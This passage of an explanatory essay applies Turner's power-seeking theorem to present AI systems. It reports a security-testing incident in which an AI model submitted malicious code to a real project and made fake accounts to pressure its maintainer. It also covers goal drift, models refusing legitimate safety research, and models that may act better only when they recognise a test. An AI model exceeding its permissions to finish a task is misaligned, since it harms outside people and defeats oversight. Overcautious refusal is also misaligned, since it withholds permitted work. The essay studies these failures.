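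Turner later added a note conceding the argument, and wrote that not listening to Ngo had been a serious error that made the work much less useful. Turner still saw some value in the theorems as results about agents that plan with an internal utility function. When announcing the 2022 paper, Turner also said that the results were informative about decision-makers that choose plans by how many diamonds or paperclips they lead to, and that moving away from optimal policies was an improvement. But Turner worried that publishing the results would reinforce a misguided picture of AI systems as utility maximisers, and had become more interested in how training builds up an agent's values.

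By 2024 Turner judged the two power-seeking papers more harshly, calling them irrelevant counting arguments in a memo prompted by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. Turner regretted having put thousands of hours into theorems of this kind, and blamed the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. Turner also thought that counting arguments provide practically no evidence that ordinary pretraining, followed by light training on human feedback, will produce schemers.

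The mathematics still holds. Turner rejects using a count of reward functions to forecast how a trained network will behave, which the theorem never covered. The memo also excludes from its argument systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and Turner remained worried about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects. Somebody chooses the goal of such a system and can change it, so it makes sense to ask how the system would behave under different goals.

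## Which present AI systems plausibly satisfy the condition

The retargetability condition applies to a function with a parameter and two sets of outcomes, but real systems don't come labelled that way. To ask whether a robot or a chatbot meets the condition, we have to decide which of its inputs is the parameter and which results belong in A and B. Five questions cover most of what the theorem needs:

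1. What is the parameter?
2. What are A and B?
3. Can the system bring about the outcomes in B?
4. Does it lean towards A whatever the parameter is?
5. Are the settings people use closed under swapping, so that if people would use one setting, they would also use the version with two outcomes exchanged?

A system can have several parameters. A developer can change a language model's training text or rewards, a user can change the instruction, and a researcher can change the numbers inside the network while it runs. The other answers depend on which parameter we pick.

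The choice of A and B determines what the conclusion is about. The conclusion matters for safety only if the outcomes in B require something like staying in operation or getting into other computers. Even then, the behavior may be harmless. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robotic mapmaker whose owners would want it to protect itself from deactivation.

We should count only the outcomes a system knows how to bring about. Turner suggested this in 2021 for planners that consider only some of their options. The counting argument still applies to this shorter list if the outcomes a planner knows how to reach with power contain copies of those it knows how to reach without power.

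A system that can't reach B and a system that leans towards A may behave identically, since both end up in A. The difference appears when they become more skilled, because the first can then reach B while the second may still lean towards A.

Turner also gave a deliberately artificial example of settings that aren't closed under swapping. A green pixel appears whenever the agent seeks power, and the designers use only utility functions that give zero to any run with a green pixel. Swapping the values of a green run and an ordinary one gives a utility function the designers wouldn't use. Turner thought it risky to rely on designers having this kind of knowledge, because they often don't know what their objectives will lead to.

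Because the same swap has to work for every parameter in the orbit that favours A, an experiment must try it on many settings.

### Reinforcement-learning agents in games and robotics

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the natural parameter is the reward function. The Go-Explore robot arm does well on all five questions. It learned to put an object on whichever of four shelves was rewarded, and someone who wants the object on one shelf could easily want it on another. DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge* fails the condition because it never finds the outcomes in B.

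Robots that travel to a destination are similar to the arm. Suppose a robot starts in one of twenty rooms and its designers can reward it for finishing in any one of them. If training works equally well for every room, the robot leaves its starting room under 19 of the 20 reward functions, and it needs a charged battery to do so. The theorem implies that the robot will tend to leave the room and keep its battery charged. It implies nothing about power over people, because neither the arm nor this robot has learned any way to affect its operators.

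Designers can include shutdown among the outcomes, as Cullen and colleagues did in their gridworlds. Their modified reward trains agents to choose evenly between short and long runs. It isn't a permutation of an ordinary coin reward, because it depends on how often the agent has already chosen each length. So how the agent treats shutdown depends on which kind of reward the designers choose, and we can't learn which they will choose by counting permutations of either kind.

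Present game-playing and robotic agents plausibly meet the condition for outcomes that their training explores well, but those outcomes seldom involve the kind of power that worries people.

### Pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has learned only to predict how a text continues. Turner and Tadepalli analysed planning and reinforcement learning. They said only that their theorem might apply in some way to training other networks.

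If the parameter is the training text, the model follows it closely, as any imitator does. But developers don't choose between existing human writing and a copy in which everyone who gives up power keeps it instead, so the settings in use aren't closed under swapping such outcomes.

A language model's prompt is easy to change. Replacing the opening of a weather report with the opening of a sonnet makes the model write a sonnet instead. The difficulty is in applying the condition's two sets of outcomes, A and B, because the outcomes here are texts. We can sort texts into A and B however we like, but a story about a machine that seizes a power station takes no more resources to write than one about a machine that shuts down. Reaching B therefore won't take power until somebody connects the text to something that acts.

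A reader of Turner's post announcing the 2022 paper asked how useful language models would get around the theorems. This is a good question because a model that can help with almost any task looks highly retargetable. The reader also asked whether training on human feedback could make a model both more capable and averse to power, yet still produce an agent that sought power on balance.

Another commenter replied that this kind of failure would probably be easy to elicit but needn't stop language models from being useful. The commenter argued that a pure predictor has no goals about the outside world, so improving its predictions doesn't automatically lead to disaster. Predictors are also very good at picking up conditions from text and applying them, so people can specify what they want bit by bit, including which means are acceptable. A short formula for human values is safe only while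 optimisation stays within limits, whereas more training makes a predictor better at applying a long, detailed specification. The commenter added that people might still use this ability badly.

*FAQ*, a question-and-answer post about this idea, calls such systems goal-agnostic. Under its weaker definition, a system qualifies if switching it on doesn't necessarily create an agent with preferences about the outside world. According to the post, this alone guarantees little. A machine with a switch that starts a malicious agent also qualifies, even though the agent would probably stop anyone from switching it back. The post's example of a useful goal-agnostic system is a language model that generates text.

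The defence covers only the predictor. In the discussion under *FAQ*, one commenter grants that an agent built from a goal-agnostic model is almost certainly not goal-agnostic itself. The theorem doesn't require a goal inside the network, so the prompt is a targeting parameter if swapping two outcomes in it swaps the results.

A pretrained model on its own does not satisfy the condition because its outputs are only text. That reason no longer applies once someone gives the model tools and a task.

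### Models fine-tuned with reward

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that people or other models rate highly. The resulting system's parameters include the reward, which only the developer can change, and the prompt, which any user can change.

Fine-tuning weakens the prompt's influence in some respects. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It describes fine-tuned models reverting to the manner of a generic, accommodating assistant when prompted to behave differently. If A is the assistant's manner and B is every other manner, these models tend towards A, and a user can't always overcome this by rewording the request.

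Researchers can also use activation steering, which adds a vector representing some concept to the network's internal activity while it writes. The choice of concept serves as the parameter. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested this on three small models with 150 concepts and 50 prompts, excluding concept-prompt pairs where the model already showed the concept without steering. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weak steering fell short of the target and strong steering overshot it. The useful range differed between models and between methods, so one strength can't be expected to work for all of them.

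Steering succeeded much less often for narrow surface features, such as emoji use or punctuation, than for broader concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which introduces the SteerEval benchmark, likewise found that steering got steadily worse as the requested behaviour became more specific.

How finely a method can steer a model affects n, which depends on how many outcomes in B can be swapped with A. If a method can move a model between broad kinds of behaviour but not between fine variations of one kind, many of those swaps don't redirect the model, and n is much smaller than the number of possible outcomes suggests. SteerEval used single-turn prompts and left out tool use and safety-critical settings, so its results provide little evidence about how steering would work on an agent in the middle of a long task.

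Fine-tuned models meet the condition for broad changes of behaviour and, less reliably, for narrow ones. They don't meet it where fine-tuning has left a default behaviour that the prompt can't change.

### Agents that follow instructions

A language-model agent runs in a loop, uses tools such as a browser or a command line, and pursues the goal given in its instruction. The instruction is the parameter, and changing it requires no retraining. A simple example is the agent that finished *Dogwood* by diplomacy when told to avoid needless conflict.

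Two experiments tested whether agents stick to the goal they receive. *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift, meaning how far an agent strays from its assigned goal, in simulated stock trading. It assigned agents to either maximise profit or minimise emissions, then put them under pressure to pursue the other goal. This design comes close to the swap in the theorem. Every agent drifted under pressure in both directions, though by very different amounts. They drifted less when the system prompt stated that the assigned goal was their only goal.

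In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the newer agents kept to their assigned goal of making a profit for a fictional hedge fund, even under the same kind of pressure. But when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift. How well a model ranked instructions by authority poorly predicted whether it resisted drift.

These results suggest that such an agent's parameter is its whole context, including the work it has already done, not only the instruction. Swapping two goals in the instruction may fail to redirect an agent whose history still reflects the old goal. As models get better at keeping to an assigned goal, the instruction should redirect them more reliably, which brings them closer to meeting the condition.

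For these agents, the question about swapping is harder to answer than the question about skill. Let A be switching off immediately and B be everything that requires running for longer. Almost nobody starts an agent to have it switch off, so nearly every instruction in use already favours B. We can therefore predict without a theorem that the agent will run until the work is done, but this doesn't imply that it would resist someone who interrupts it.

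In a more interesting pair, A contains the results an agent can achieve within its permissions, and B contains the results that require exceeding them. B may be far larger, but people mostly ask for things they expect the agent to achieve with the access it has, so swapping an outcome in A with one in B usually gives an instruction that nobody would write.

A user's instruction can point to B by accident, though. If the permitted route fails and a forbidden one remains open, the agent can produce the requested result only by breaking the rules.

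### A replay in which new facts changed nothing

Something like this happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models can break into computer networks. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it also had internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, with Anthropic's general-release safeguards switched off.

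Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with altered inputs in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the model continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet's replies. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

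With about four added statements, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The 16 statements gave the model new facts without changing its task. Facts change what an agent does only if they matter to its goal. A maximiser whose only goal was to retrieve the data would treat a real maintainer and a simulated one alike. Mythos 5 could evidently tell the two apart when asked, so the failure was in acting on that judgement.

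Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They found many clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no such arguments that the maintainer was real. They suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they had no details of the training and call their evidence indirect.

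Let A be the runs in which the model leaves the maintainer alone and B the runs in which it attacks. With only facts added, every run ended in B. No setting favoured A, so the condition holds vacuously, as it does for a rule that always picks the cherry. A lack of redirectability is a safety feature in an agent that always accepts shutdown, but in these runs the model always attacked.

The prohibition redirected the model in 22 of 25 runs. It was awkwardly placed, inside a summary that otherwise described an attack in progress. People normally put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message, and this replay didn't test whether they work better there.

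Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But each model continued from Mythos 5's summary, in which the attack was already under way. Agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* also adopted the direction of an earlier agent's work, and this may explain part of the result. Two of the six, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, almost never went this far in a separate test that didn't start them in the middle of an attack.

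### Refusal as a bias towards A

Developers train models to refuse some requests. In the theorem's terms, they try to create a tendency towards A, where A contains the runs that end with nothing done.

Suppose an agent can receive ten instructions, one of which is to stop at once, and follows whichever one it receives. One instruction favours stopping (A) and nine favour continuing (B). If developers train the agent to refuse six of the nine tasks, seven instructions favour A and three favour B, which reverses the tendency. If each refusal holds only 80% of the time, the count is still seven to three, but an agent that receives all ten instructions equally often does a forbidden task 12% of the time. If refusals fail more than half the time, the count returns to nine to one in favour of B, because refusal training leaves the agent's skills intact.

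Refusals also make agents less useful. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Developers who want useful agents so have a reason to keep the list of refused tasks short.

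A refusal that responds to the request can also miss harm that arises from the steps. In the July incident, the assigned task was legitimate and the attack was a means to it. To see how common this is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and the main reason their reasoning gave when they held back:

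| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

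The last two rows have the same rate for different reasons. If the models' reasoning is a fair guide, Opus 5.5 leaned towards A, while GPT-5.5 mostly couldn't see a way to reach B. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's inclinations would be more likely to attack, and the rate did rise to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain this rise and the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

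The newer Claude models are the best evidence here on whether changes in training can redirect behaviour. The rate fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1. If different training caused the fall, developers can change this behaviour a great deal, and in the direction they want. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognise the challenges as tests of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than better recognition. If a model leans towards A only when it recognises a test, that lean would not protect anyone outside tests.

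The same doubt makes it hard to answer the reader's question about whether capability could outweigh an aversion to power. A strong enough fixed bias towards A suppresses the tendency, as it does for the Pac-Man who goes to the ghost 60% of the time whatever his utilities. To apply this to a language model, we would have to know how strong the bias is when the model doesn't think anyone is checking.

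Among present systems, instruction-following agents most plausibly meet the condition in a way that matters for safety. They respond to a wide range of instructions, they can increasingly reach outcomes outside their permissions, and they aren't yet reliably averse to those outcomes. The weakest part of the case is still whether they meet the swapping requirement, because users rarely ask for anything that requires breaking the rules.

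### Measuring retargetability directly

In simulation, we can test whether a training process meets Turner's criterion by training policies on varied reward functions, then training again with the rewards of two outcomes swapped.

Four different rewards can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways, so training 100 policies on each assignment takes 2,400 runs. That is practical for a small simulated robot but not for a large language model. Even with 100 policies per assignment, if 70% reach the target before a reward swap and 60% after it, the difference could be due to chance.

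It is unclear whether anyone has run the test in this form. The robot arm experiment covers part of the test, for four reward functions. The steering experiments cover many more targets, but they change a model's internal activity instead of its training. AISI's replay changed the facts while keeping the task the same.

A language-model agent can be tested with less effort by swapping outcomes in its instruction. One instruction could ask the agent to retrieve data from network X and leave project Y alone, and another could ask it to find flaws in project Y and leave network X alone. Repeating this over many pairs, both with a fresh context and with a record of earlier work, would show whether the same swap works across an orbit. It would also distinguish a failure to respond to the instruction from a failure to respond to that record.

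If training can't be redirected even for reasonable objectives, Turner would conclude that retargetability isn't the cause of any convergence on power-seeking in that environment. It could still have another cause, such as imitation of people who seek power. A positive result would establish the tendency only for the tested rewards and the chosen A and B. Turner suggested treating high retargetability in realistic settings, over longer and longer tasks, as a "fire alarm", but companies have a commercial reason to build highly retargetable training processes regardless.

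Positive results are easier to trust than negative ones, because reaching B after a swap proves that a policy can do so, while staying in A may mean that it recognised the test. The newer Claude models' low attack rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.
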